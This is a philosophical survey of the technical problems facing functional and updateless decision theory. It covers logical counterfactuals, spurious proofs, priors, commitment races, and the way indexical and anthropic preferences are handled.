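Some critics doubt that FDT recommends anything in Bomb, or in almost any other case, though both sides of the argument about Bomb assume that it recommends taking Left. To apply FDT, an agent has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different output than it does, and nobody has explained how to do this in general.

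### Why a follower of FDT has to suppose the impossible

A decision function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so a function that returns "one box" could not have returned "both boxes" for that input, however different the world had been. But to compare the two outputs, the agent must consider what would have happened if her function had returned the other one. Researchers call a conditional like this, whose premise is impossible, a counterpossible or a logical counterfactual.

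Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would define FDT using an operator that took any logical sentence and returned the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. They don't know how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph instead. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Their worked examples are easy to follow only because the graph already specifies what would be different if the agent's decision procedure had a different output.

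They also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which sounds possible because people can decide in different ways. However, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she actually uses. If she imagines replacing it while the predictor's model stays the same, the prediction doesn't change, and taking both boxes looks better. To get the right answer, she must also imagine that anyone modelling her old function would get the new function's outputs. The old function would then have to return something it cannot return, which is the original problem again.

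### Why the usual account of "if" does not help

Philosophers usually interpret such conditionals using Stalnaker and Lewis's account. On this account, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most like ours among those where A happens. If A is impossible, there is no world where A happens and C doesn't, so the conditional is true whatever C is.

Suppose the agent's function in fact returns "one box". Both of these are then true:

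- If it had returned "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty.
- If it had returned "both boxes", the opaque box would have contained a million dollars.

This makes expected utility useless. Suppose the agent knows what her function returns, and uses Gibbard and Harper's formula to evaluate its possible outputs. She gives both conditionals a probability of 1, so "both boxes" is worth

1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

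"One box" is worth only $990,000, so she should apparently take both. But if her function in fact returns "both boxes", that output is worth $11,000, and the impossible output "one box" appears to be worth $1,000,000. Whatever the function returns, the other output looks better. The probabilities for the impossible output add up to 2, so its total isn't an expected value.

Schwarz reaches a similar result by considering how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who reasoned this way would conclude both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars. MacAskill adds that physics depends on arithmetic, so a world in which a sum came out differently might have no atoms,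 and therefore no boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false and only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also think that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and that people already answer such questions fairly well.

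The comparison with mathematicians helps only if the agent doesn't yet know her function's output. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so when mathematicians suppose it false, their supposition may be correct. An agent who is still deliberating may likewise not know her output, and several attempts to repair FDT rely on this.

### Using conditional probability

The simplest repair is to use conditional probability. The agent considers how much she would expect to receive if she learned that her function returned a given output. She has to be unsure of her output, but doesn't have to imagine an impossible world.

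The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. An agent who has worked out her own output gives every other output probability zero. Schwarz notes that many theorists allow conditional probabilities even then. But those probabilities still have to be specified when the condition is logically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal definition for such cases.

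A logical inductor might help. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs for longer, so it can represent uncertainty about statements that its axioms already prove or disprove. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski calls this significant progress, but says that researchers have so far used it to define only an evidential kind of conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

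Bentham's Bulldog argues that using conditional probabilities turns FDT into updateless EDT. He imagines a gene that makes people likely to take both boxes, and a predictor who looks only at whether they have it. If an agent's function returns "one box", that is evidence that she lacks the gene and that the million is there, so she would take one box. But FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes here, because the predictor hasn't modelled her reasoning. The same problem arises in the smoking lesion case. If her function returns "smoke", that is evidence that she has the lesion, so she would refrain.

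An agent in the smoking lesion problem could try to consider only the evidence her output gives about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case in which an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so under this rule she should again refrain from smoking.

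This is a serious objection for anyone who prefers FDT to EDT because of the smoking lesion. It matters less to someone who doubts that the lesion problem is a good test, or who is satisfied with updateless EDT. They can accept the repair, but have to give up the claim that FDT is a distinct theory.

*Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, describes another case. Early in her life, a woman finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money wouldn't help keep her alive, even through a logical dependence. But given the proof, learning that she will burn it would be wonderful news, because it would mean she won't die soon. If she should keep her $10, conditional probabilities that take the proof into account lead her to the wrong choice. A follower of updateless EDT could avoid this by judging policies by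 the probabilities she had before she found the proof, but she would then have to be updateless about mathematics as well as about what she observes.

### Searching for proofs

An artificial agent that can read its own source code might try to prove what each choice would lead to. Suppose the agent must choose between $5 and $10, and a second program, the world, pays it whichever amount it chooses. The agent searches for proofs of statements of this form:

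*If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y.*

If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes $5. If it finds none before its time runs out, it takes $10. This looks safe, since the agent really would get $5 for choosing $5 and $10 for choosing $10. But in formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Now consider a statement Z:

*If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0.*

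The agent ends up proving Z as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of Z that the agent's search will find.
2. The agent then takes $5, because 5 is larger than 0.
3. The world pays it $5, so the first half of Z is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of Z has a false "if" part and is also true.
5. Therefore, if Z has such a proof, Z is true.

The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning too. According to Löb's theorem (1955), a system of the usual kind that can prove "if Z is provable, then Z is true" can also prove Z. So if the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of Z and takes $5. The proof is valid, but the agent turns down $10 because of a conditional that is true only because it turns down $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

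Modal UDT, a simplified theory that Demski cites as evidence that FDT can be made precise, avoids the mistake by having the agent start with the best outcome and look for an act that provably leads to it. Here the agent looks for an act that yields $10, and can easily prove that taking $10 does. If its proof system proves only truths, it cannot find a spurious proof that taking $5 yields $10, because it would then take $5 and get only $5, making the proved statement false.

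This works for the choice between $5 and $10, but modal UDT assumes that the agent can find any proof that exists, which no real computer can guarantee. It also works best when the agent can prove how its output relates to the prediction. That is easy if the predictor runs the same program, but much harder if the predictor has only a rough impression of the agent. Demski acknowledges that agents using simplified theories of this kind take both boxes in some problems where supporters would prefer them to take one.

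### Counterpossibles for artificial agents

Most agents may not need counterpossibles. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that only agents who are certain which algorithm they use need them. He favours CDT, but thinks FDT's problem with counterpossibles can be solved.

Kocurek's argument relies on a familiar kind of ambiguity. "My decision algorithm" can refer to a particular function or to whichever function the agent uses. A particular function cannot return a different output, but the agent could have used a different function. Similarly, the number of planets is eight and could have been nine, but the number eight could not have been nine. Most people don't know what function describes their decisions, so they can suppose that their algorithm, whatever it is, returns "one box" without supposing anything impossible. Kocurek finds that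 this version of FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. Schwarz had similarly wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box.

This seems to work well for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined the agent and would probably have noticed if she had used a different algorithm. It works less well for deterministic twins, because if one twin had used a different algorithm, the other would presumably still have used the old one, unless the change came before the copying. Someone who wants the twins to cooperate must therefore say how far back to imagine the change. Updateless CDT recommends defecting against a twin for much the same reason.

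An artificial agent that knows its source code may remain certain which function it uses even while supposing that the function returns something else. It then cannot avoid counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. Of the existing accounts Kocurek mentions, some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity, while others add necessary facts to causal graphs. In his own account, the agent changes how it interprets the words in the supposition. When people say "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets", they usually imagine a looser definition of "planet", not a larger Pluto. In the same way, an agent can look for an interpretation under which "my function returns both boxes" is true, and see what else is true under it.

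Schwarz objects that supposing a function returns the wrong output conflicts with probability theory. An agent who supposes this about her own function is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of some premises and certain that one of their consequences is false, which probability theory rules out. Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. Under an impossible supposition, the agent may use "not" in an unusual sense and be certain of a sentence that looks like a contradiction. The theorist, who uses "not" in the ordinary sense, can still assign every real contradiction a probability of zero.

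But Kocurek's account doesn't settle which interpretation the agent should use. In Newcomb's problem, she could choose one under which her function and the predictor's model of it return "both boxes", or one under which only her function does, and these would lead her to opposite choices. Kocurek says that only some interpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, and he accepts that the problem therefore "lingers". He suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which graphs or rankings of worlds earn them the most utility, though he would still prefer an account of how they should judge.

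Schwarz also asks what to keep fixed when we suppose that FDT had given a different answer in this problem. If its answers to other problems would change too, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply the missing graph by looking at which facts are still informative once the agent knows others. For example, if she knows what two numbers add up to, one calculator's display tells her nothing more about what another working calculator will show. This suggests that arrows should run from the sum to both displays, with none between the displays. But the agent can find such patterns only among facts she is unsure of, so she needs some way to set aside what she already knows, perhaps by going back to an earlier stage of a logical inductor. The essay also suggests measuring how much the arguments for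 two facts have in common, so that facts are related if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other.

The hitchhiker, too, has to set aside her observation that she has reached the city, or she would refuse to pay. In her graph, being in the city depends on her function's output, so she can't hold it fixed when she imagines changing that output. The essay admits that several graphs can fit the same probabilities and that one step in its procedure still relies on intuition.

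### When two systems run the same algorithm

The agent also needs to know which other systems are computing her function. MacAskill illustrates the difficulty with two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, both calculators do the same arithmetic and write the answers differently. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her.

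Stuart Armstrong replied that the agent needs only a systematic correspondence between the two. If she outputs "one box" and her simulation outputs "une boîte", the difference in language doesn't affect what she will receive. This seems right for the calculators. Anyone who knows what one displays can easily work out what the other displays, so they are related under the proof test in *Operationalizing FDT*.

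But if any correspondence is enough, unrelated things may count as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines that some process in the American economy happens to match it. If the agent supposed that her function returned a different output, she would have to suppose that the economy changed too, which might affect her choice for no good reason.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay answered with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Chalmers describes a computation as a set of components, each with its own state, and rules for how those states change. A physical system implements the computation if its parts correspond to the components and follow the rules, and would also have followed them from other starting states and with other inputs. This last condition excludes most accidental matches, since an economy that happened to go through the right sequence of states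 once would probably not have followed the rules under different conditions. The reader says the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels.

Chalmers's account makes MacAskill's claim that there is no fact of the matter much less persuasive. However, it doesn't specify how much detail the agent should include in describing a computation. Two calculators whose internal components add in different ways implement different computations when described in detail, but the same one when described simply as adding. Yudkowsky and Soares want calculators of different designs to count as computing the same function, so they need the simpler description. But if the description is too simple, anything that outputs "one box" may count as computing the agent's function.

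Applying FDT is even harder when the predictor's program only resembles the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether the predictor's program would also have returned "both boxes" in the impossible case where the agent's did, and says there is clearly no answer. He concludes that FDT gives no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

How much this matters depends on whether the answer is missing or only vague. Let d be the amount by which the probability of the million would rise if her function returned "one box" instead of "both boxes". Taking one box is better if

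d × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or if d is above 0.001. A supporter who can justify any value between 10% and 90% therefore gets a clear recommendation without knowing the exact figure. But if there is no fact about d at all, saying that the required value is small doesn't help.

MacAskill also describes predictors that don't model the agent's reasoning. Such a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes, although many people who favour one box don't think it matters how the predictor works. Demski is willing to take both boxes in some of these cases, but adds that nationality might still be linked to the agent's reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that influences how they choose. If one of them imagines choosing differently, she might also imagine the others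 choosing differently, but this may not be enough to change a prediction about Scots in general.

MacAskill thinks it implausible that a tiny change could turn a mere correlation into a prediction and reverse what the agent should do. Several commenters replied that small changes often reverse decisions, as when a slight price increase makes someone choose another hotel. This is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees, because the two options are then equally good at the point where the recommendation changes. But if a system either counts as computing the agent's function or doesn't, the hotel comparison fails because the value of taking one box could jump.

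### Whether CDT has the same problem

The best defence of FDT is that its rivals also rely on things nobody has fully defined. An agent who follows CDT needs to know what her act would cause, and the theory doesn't tell her how to find out. Demski points out that CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as given. Lewis's closest worlds depend on judgements about which similarities matter, and it is hard to explain what an intervention is without using the idea of a cause. EDT also has difficulty with an agent that can prove what it will do, because the alternatives then have zero probability.

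Demski doubts that physical causes are always easier to discover than logical ones. A robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation's moves than to learn that the two run on separate computers. He also argued that physics is mathematics, so CDT must eventually handle logical counterfactuals too. He withdrew this argument after a reader pointed out that in a mathematical model of a physical system, one can change the system's state at some moment and calculate what follows.

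Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that CDT, like FDT, involves impossible suppositions, because its followers imagine their acts changing while their decision functions stay the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that when a causal theorist imagines taking one box, she imagines her decision function returning "one box". The formulations of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms do not require anything impossible, and he thinks Pearl's probably doesn't either.

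Schwarz's reply is convincing about impossibility. Even if the past and the laws of nature determine that a program will output "one box", worlds with a different past, slightly different laws, or a hardware fault that changes the output are logically possible. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's conditions for a correct causal model, one of which is that its variables can take their values in any combination. A graph with a node for the output of a fixed function doesn't meet this condition, because that node has only one possible value.

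The comparison with CDT therefore shows that an incomplete definition is not enough to reject a theory, but not that the two theories are equally incomplete. Researchers can often test a causal claim by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl explains how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and they know of no comparable method for subjunctive dependence. An experimenter can replace a program or give it different inputs, but cannot make the same function return a different output for the same input.

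### The cases that survive

FDT is most clearly defined when two systems run the same program on the same inputs. Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. An agent with a deterministic twin doesn't need a general theory of how functions resemble each other. She can prove that both twins will cooperate if their program cooperates on this input, and that both will defect if it defects. She still has to decide by comparing these two results, which a causal theorist would refuse to do, but FDT's recommendation is clear.

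| Case | How the other system is related to the agent | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic twins | Same program, same inputs | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation | Same program, same inputs | One box |
| Bomb, if an exact simulation also sees a bomb | Same program and inputs, apart from very rare errors | Left |
| Newcomb's problem with a judge of character | A rough model of how she thinks | One box, if d has a value above 0.001 |
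| Newcomb's problem with nationality as the only clue | Perhaps some shared influences | Probably both boxes |
| Schwarz's father and son | Supposedly the same theory, used by different people | Unclear without more detail |

Bomb is one of the clear cases, so supporters can't avoid MacAskill's counterexample by saying that FDT is too vague to apply to it. The hitchhiker case is less clear, because the driver reads faces and may not be computing anything like the hitchhiker's decision function. A supporter can treat the driver's judgement as a rough model of her reasoning, but then has to explain why a rough model is enough.

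UDT can be more precise than FDT if someone specifies the problem fully. Demski describes UDT using game trees, diagrams that show every choice and chance event in a problem. An exact simulation and the real agent appear at different points on the tree, but neither can tell which point it has reached, so any policy must assign them the same act. Finding the best policy then requires no counterpossibles. But whoever draws the tree has already assumed that the simulation and the agent must act alike. That assumption is easy to justify for an exact copy, but a theory of logical counterfactuals was supposed to settle whether it also holds when a driver reads a stranger's face or when two people merely think alike.

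## Unsolved problems that updateless decision theory raises

Demski's game trees make UDT precise only after someone has supplied the probabilities, players and payoffs. A real agent would have to work these out itself, and several of UDT's unsolved problems arise when it tries. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists seven problems, thinks most of them are wide open, and says he is not sure whether the theory he invented is "even on the right track".

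One of the seven problems is how to define logical counterfactuals, which critics also point to as a gap in FDT. The others concern an agent's starting beliefs, its dealings with other agents, and its idea of which agent it is.

Dai recalls that UDT once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several puzzles at once: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins, and how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, the puzzle that first led him towards updatelessness. Nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open. One reader replied that UDT is still an advance because its intuition is more satisfying than that of CDT or EDT, even if a full formal version is hard to find.

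### Choosing the prior

Because a follower of UDT never updates her prior, her decisions depend heavily on what it contains. In counterfactual mugging, we are given her prior, in which the coin is fair and Omega is honest. Outside a thought experiment, she would have to learn these things. To learn them, she needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many different worlds, including some strange ones.

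Demski illustrates the trouble with a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Suppose her prior gives a probability of s to finding herself among the lizards, who would pay her R dollars for such a policy, and 1 − s to finding herself on Earth and meeting Omega. Being someone who pays Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, so she should refuse if

s × R > (1 − s) × $4,950

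If s is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If s is one in a million, the lizards must offer about $5 billion. An agent who updates can ignore the lizards once she sees that she lives on Earth, but a follower of UDT can't, because the lizards' reward depends on her whole policy, including what she does on Earth.

A reader objected that ordinary agents have the same trouble. Someone might start out confident that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would give both the god and the lizards very little weight. Demski answered that an agent who updates can also lower the probability of the god in response to evidence, whereas nothing a follower of UDT sees on Earth lowers the weight of the lizards. He seems right about this difference, which means that UDT needs a much better prior than its rivals do. Nobody has a complete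 account of what makes a prior good enough.

In another of Demski's cases, Omega comes back every week and asks the agent for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid on tails. Every request has the same expected value as the first, so UDT recommends paying forever. After two years she has handed over $10,400 for the benefit of a version of herself who never existed. Someone willing to make the first payment has no obvious reason to stop, but Demski suspects that many people would start to feel foolish. An agent that eventually "faces facts" and stops paying limits its losses, but it abandons a plan that it would have wanted to stick to at the start.

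### A digit of pi in place of a coin

Omega can also replace the coin with a calculation. Suppose it asks her for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and gives her $10,000 if the digit is odd and it predicted that she would pay if the digit were even. Before she knows the digit, she should treat odd and even as equally likely, so paying is again the better policy, by an average of $4,950. Omega then shows her a proof that the digit is even.

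A coin that landed tails might have landed heads, but the digit could not have been odd. Even so, before she saw the proof, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying, just as she would have before the coin toss. If she refuses, learning the proof has made her dynamically inconsistent, and if she pays, she gives up $100 for the sake of a world that involves a contradiction.

To justify paying, she must be updateless about logic, which means choosing her policy from a state of ignorance about mathematics as well as the world. How ignorant she should be is unclear, but she can't set aside everything she knows, because she needs arithmetic to compare policies. A natural method is to run a logical inductor for a limited time and choose a policy using its probabilities. If she stops it early, those probabilities may be close to arbitrary, and she may commit herself because of mistakes that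 a little more thought would have corrected. If she runs it long enough to give the right digit, she refuses to pay.

Paying has some appeal when Omega uses a digit of pi that nobody has memorised, but much less when it uses the first digit after the decimal point, which most people have known to be 1 since school.

Demski and a colleague have tried to build a logically updateless theory out of logical inductors. In the discussion of Dai's post, the colleague said they had run into several of the problems on Dai's list, including commitment races and how to define logical conditionals.

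### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from giving it a low probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. They worry that an advanced AI might commit to a policy early and then discover something that makes the policy catastrophic.

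Their example is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her whole policy and then moves first. She gets 0 if she dares (drives straight on) and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. UDT therefore recommends always daring.

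Now suppose there is a probability c that the predictor is "crazy" and dares whatever her policy is. Her options are then worth

- Always dare: −10 × c
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

so always daring is better only if c is below 0.1.

But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She decides always to dare, then sees the predictor dare, which she had believed impossible. She now realizes that the predictor may be crazy. A closed-minded agent would stick to her policy and risk a crash. An open-minded agent would ask what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and follow whichever policy still open to her is best under that prior. If she thinks she should have given a crazy predictor a probability of one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

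Alice gives the possibility of a crazy predictor the weight it should have had before the game began, whereas ordinary updating would raise its probability once she saw the predictor dare. She can therefore still pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, where she learns which way a coin fell but doesn't discover any new possibilities.

Open-mindedness can leave an agent open to exploitation. A normal predictor who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare deliberately to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an open-minded agent cannot, in general, both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They think she should follow the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit her.

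Their proposal specifies when an agent should revise her prior, but assumes she has some method for choosing the new one. They mention two possible methods, treating all possibilities as equally likely and favouring simple hypotheses, and add that she might later reject whichever method she used.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski offers a more definite method in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He has in mind an AI that has to learn what people value. Its designers know that people value either rainbows or puppies, and give each hypothesis a probability of one half. The AI will find out which is true within seconds of being switched on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Three of the AI's policies are worth

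- Always make rainbows: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- Always make puppies: 0.5 × 90 = 45
- Make whatever people turn out to value: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95

UDT gives the sensible answer here if people care only about their own world, but they might care about other possible worlds too. People who value rainbows might also want rainbows in the merely possible world where people value puppies, and likewise for people who value puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Making whatever people value is still worth 95, because under each hypothesis about what people value, the AI makes it in only one of the two worlds. UDT therefore recommends making rainbows in both worlds, even after the AI has learned that people value puppies.

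Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an agent that updated normally would do. It departs from this only when that benefits them all, and it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. In the rainbow case, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Extra rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no deal benefits both, and the AI gives people what they value. In other cases the hypotheses can trade across worlds and both do better, so the AI keeps some of the benefits of being updateless.

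One reader thought UDT was right to recommend rainbows, because if both groups care equally about the two worlds, the AI might as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, assuming the even odds describe what people want. If they instead describe uncertainty about what people want, rainbows everywhere would be an avoidable disaster for people who value puppies. This is a good reason to prefer his rule, but the rule gives up 5 points of expected utility by the designers' own prior. Demski accepts this and says the AI in effect replaces their honest prior with a "fair" one determined by the bargaining.

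The rule also fails when one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues. Nothing can benefit both, so the product of the gains is never above zero, and the rule can't distinguish an improvement for all the other hypotheses from no improvement. Demski says a very broad set of hypotheses would contain many such pairs. His proposal improves on earlier discussions, which lacked a concrete rule, but it doesn't settle which prior to use. According to the LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, UDT still "in some senses, does not learn".

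### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

Even with the right prior, followers of these theories can do worse than followers of CDT. Dai's example uses timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. Two agents follow TDT and one follows CDT. Someone picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once. All three know how many agents follow each theory, but nobody knows which theory their partner follows. Each player's payoffs are

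| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A TDT agent is equally likely to meet the other TDT agent, who will choose as it does, or the CDT agent, who will defect. Its options are worth

- Cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
- Defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

so it cooperates. The CDT agent only ever meets cooperators, so it defects and gets 5. If it converted to TDT, all three would cooperate and it would get 3.

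Dai finds this puzzling because the best argument for theories like UDT had been that a follower of CDT would want to adopt something similar, but the CDT agent in this case would not. The case also counts against the claim that followers of FDT do at least as well as anyone else in fair problems. The CDT agent doesn't benefit just from being in the minority, because if two agents followed CDT and one followed TDT, all three would defect and get 1.

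The advantage persists in a large population. Let p be the proportion of CDT agents. TDT agents get 3 × (1 − p) if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate as long as p is below two thirds. While they cooperate, CDT agents get 5 × (1 − p) + p, which is 2 − p more. If agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, CDT will spread until about two thirds of the population follow it. TDT agents will then defect too, and everyone will get 1.

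Topper (2020) simulated direct competition between followers of FDT and followers of other theories in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, and argues that FDT could outperform the others. Dai's example suggests that the outcome of any such contest will depend on whether the agents can tell who follows which theory.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considers a larger version with one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT. The first of his two replies is that the CDT agent succeeds because it differs from the others, not because it follows CDT. An agent with a slightly different algorithm, which he calls LDT-Prime, could also defect while the rest cooperated, and would still get the million in Newcomb's problem.

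His second reply is that the contest is unfair. Suppose that two days ago Omega predicted whether the LDT algorithm would pick up a $20 bill from the street, and bombed an orphanage if it would. An LDT agent leaves the bill, while a CDT agent picks it up and thinks that anyone could have done the same, since Omega has already gone. But only the LDT agent's choice had any bearing on whether Omega bombed the orphanage. Similarly, an LDT agent in the tournament faces opponents who will mirror its choice, and the CDT agent doesn't.

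Yudkowsky nevertheless concedes that such cases seem to technically refute the general claim that LDT's followers end up rich on a strictly larger class of fair problems. He also grants that the tournament seems fairly natural. A reader added that the LDT agents do as well as they can in their own position, since they would all get less if they defected. This is true, and it shows that cooperating isn't a mistake for them, but it gives the CDT agent no reason to join them.

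The reply about LDT-Prime creates another problem. If a slight difference in code lets an agent defect safely, then any two followers of UDT with slightly different programs might defect against each other. Dai says the hope was that their choices would stay linked despite such differences, since otherwise cooperation between them would have little practical importance. Supporters therefore can't claim both that LDT-Prime escapes this link and that separately written programs are linked closely enough to cooperate.

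Dai's readers suggested other solutions. One compared the CDT agent to someone who knows he can cheat without being caught. Dai answered a similar suggestion by pointing out that nobody has been tricked, because everyone knows one of the three follows CDT. Another reader proposed that the TDT agents all defect, to discourage people from creating CDT agents. This could deter a designer who responds to incentives, but not a random mutation.

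A third suggestion was that TDT agents do worse because each is, in effect, looking after a larger group. Dai doubted that they care about each other at all, since a TDT agent that could safely attack another and take its resources would do so. The reader replied that an agent might wake up with its own values still in a sealed envelope and, before opening it, commit to cooperating with everyone in the same position. That would protect the other agent, but it requires an agent to be updateless even about its own values.

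### Commitment races

In a game of Chicken between two ordinary drivers, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other can see that she will not swerve. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay that Macé and colleagues quote, generalises this to any agents who can influence others by committing themselves. Such agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, before the others do, but also a reason to wait so that they can learn and think more. The danger is that they bind themselves while they still know very little, and if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, both get −10.

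An agent who can foresee the other's commitment can avoid a crash, but the race continues in what Dai calls logical time, where an agent gains the advantage if the other takes its decision as given. Suppose that Alice works out that Bob's program will always dare. She would now lose 10 by daring, so she has a strong reason to swerve. If she had fixed a policy of always daring before thinking about Bob, he might have worked that out and swerved himself. Each agent can therefore gain an advantage by refusing to think about the other.

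Supporters of updatelessness can reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. If Alice's policy is to dare whatever she learns, finding out about Bob doesn't weaken her position. This is a fair answer to the worry that she has to stay ignorant, but it leaves open which policy she should choose. If Bob is also updateless and has an equally optimistic prior about who will give way, both dare and crash. They avoid this only if their priors happen to lead them to compatible policies.

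The race also makes it harder to choose a prior. An agent who chooses her policy from a more ignorant state moves earlier in logical time, which strengthens her position but makes her more likely to overlook something important. An open-minded agent can correct the oversight later, but opponents who know this may exploit her. Dai says more generally that game theory under UDT is more confusing than anything followers of CDT have to deal with.

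### Preferences about "me"

Most people care more about what happens to themselves than to an exact copy. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because the word "me" refers to a different person depending on who uses it. UDT can't represent them, because it assigns utilities only to whole histories of the world. "I am the copy in the left-hand room" is not a fact about the history, so it can't affect what either copy should do.

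Dai says indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them would want to change them. In the ice cream case, for example, the person about to be copied would want to stop his later self from choosing the single scoop. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, and Dai asks what humans, who seem to have them, should do.

A reader suggested that copies could serve the interests of the original whenever they were unsure which one they were. Another doubted that there is always a clear original. The first reader answered that the copies could then ask whom the original would have named as her successor if she had foreseen the situation. This might work for someone who is copied once and has time to plan, but her preferences may not determine whom she would have named.

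Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the preferences are at fault. She compares them to the impatience of people who plan to save money next year but spend it when next year comes. In both cases, versions of the same person want different things, and a rational agent should settle the conflict by negotiating with itself. But the comparison works best before the copying, because afterwards a selfish copy who already has what it wants has nothing to gain from negotiating.

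### Anthropic reasoning as a matter of preference

Anthropic reasoning concerns what an agent should infer from the fact that she exists, or is in one place rather than another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while the agent is asleep. If it lands heads, she wakes up as usual. If it lands tails, two identical copies of her wake up in identical rooms. When she wakes, what probability should she give to tails? Some people say one half, because the coin was fair and she learned nothing she did not expect. Others say two thirds, because if the experiment were repeated many times, two thirds of those who woke up would be in the tails case.

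Under UDT, she can choose without answering. Suppose everyone who wakes may buy a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The value of a policy of buying depends on how she values money that goes to two copies:

- If she adds their winnings together: 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × (2 × $0.40) = $0.10
- If she takes their average: 0.5 × (−$0.60) + 0.5 × $0.40 = −$0.10

She buys in the first case, as if she thought tails had a probability of two thirds, and refuses in the second, as if she thought it was one half. This turns an apparent disagreement about probability into a disagreement about what to value.

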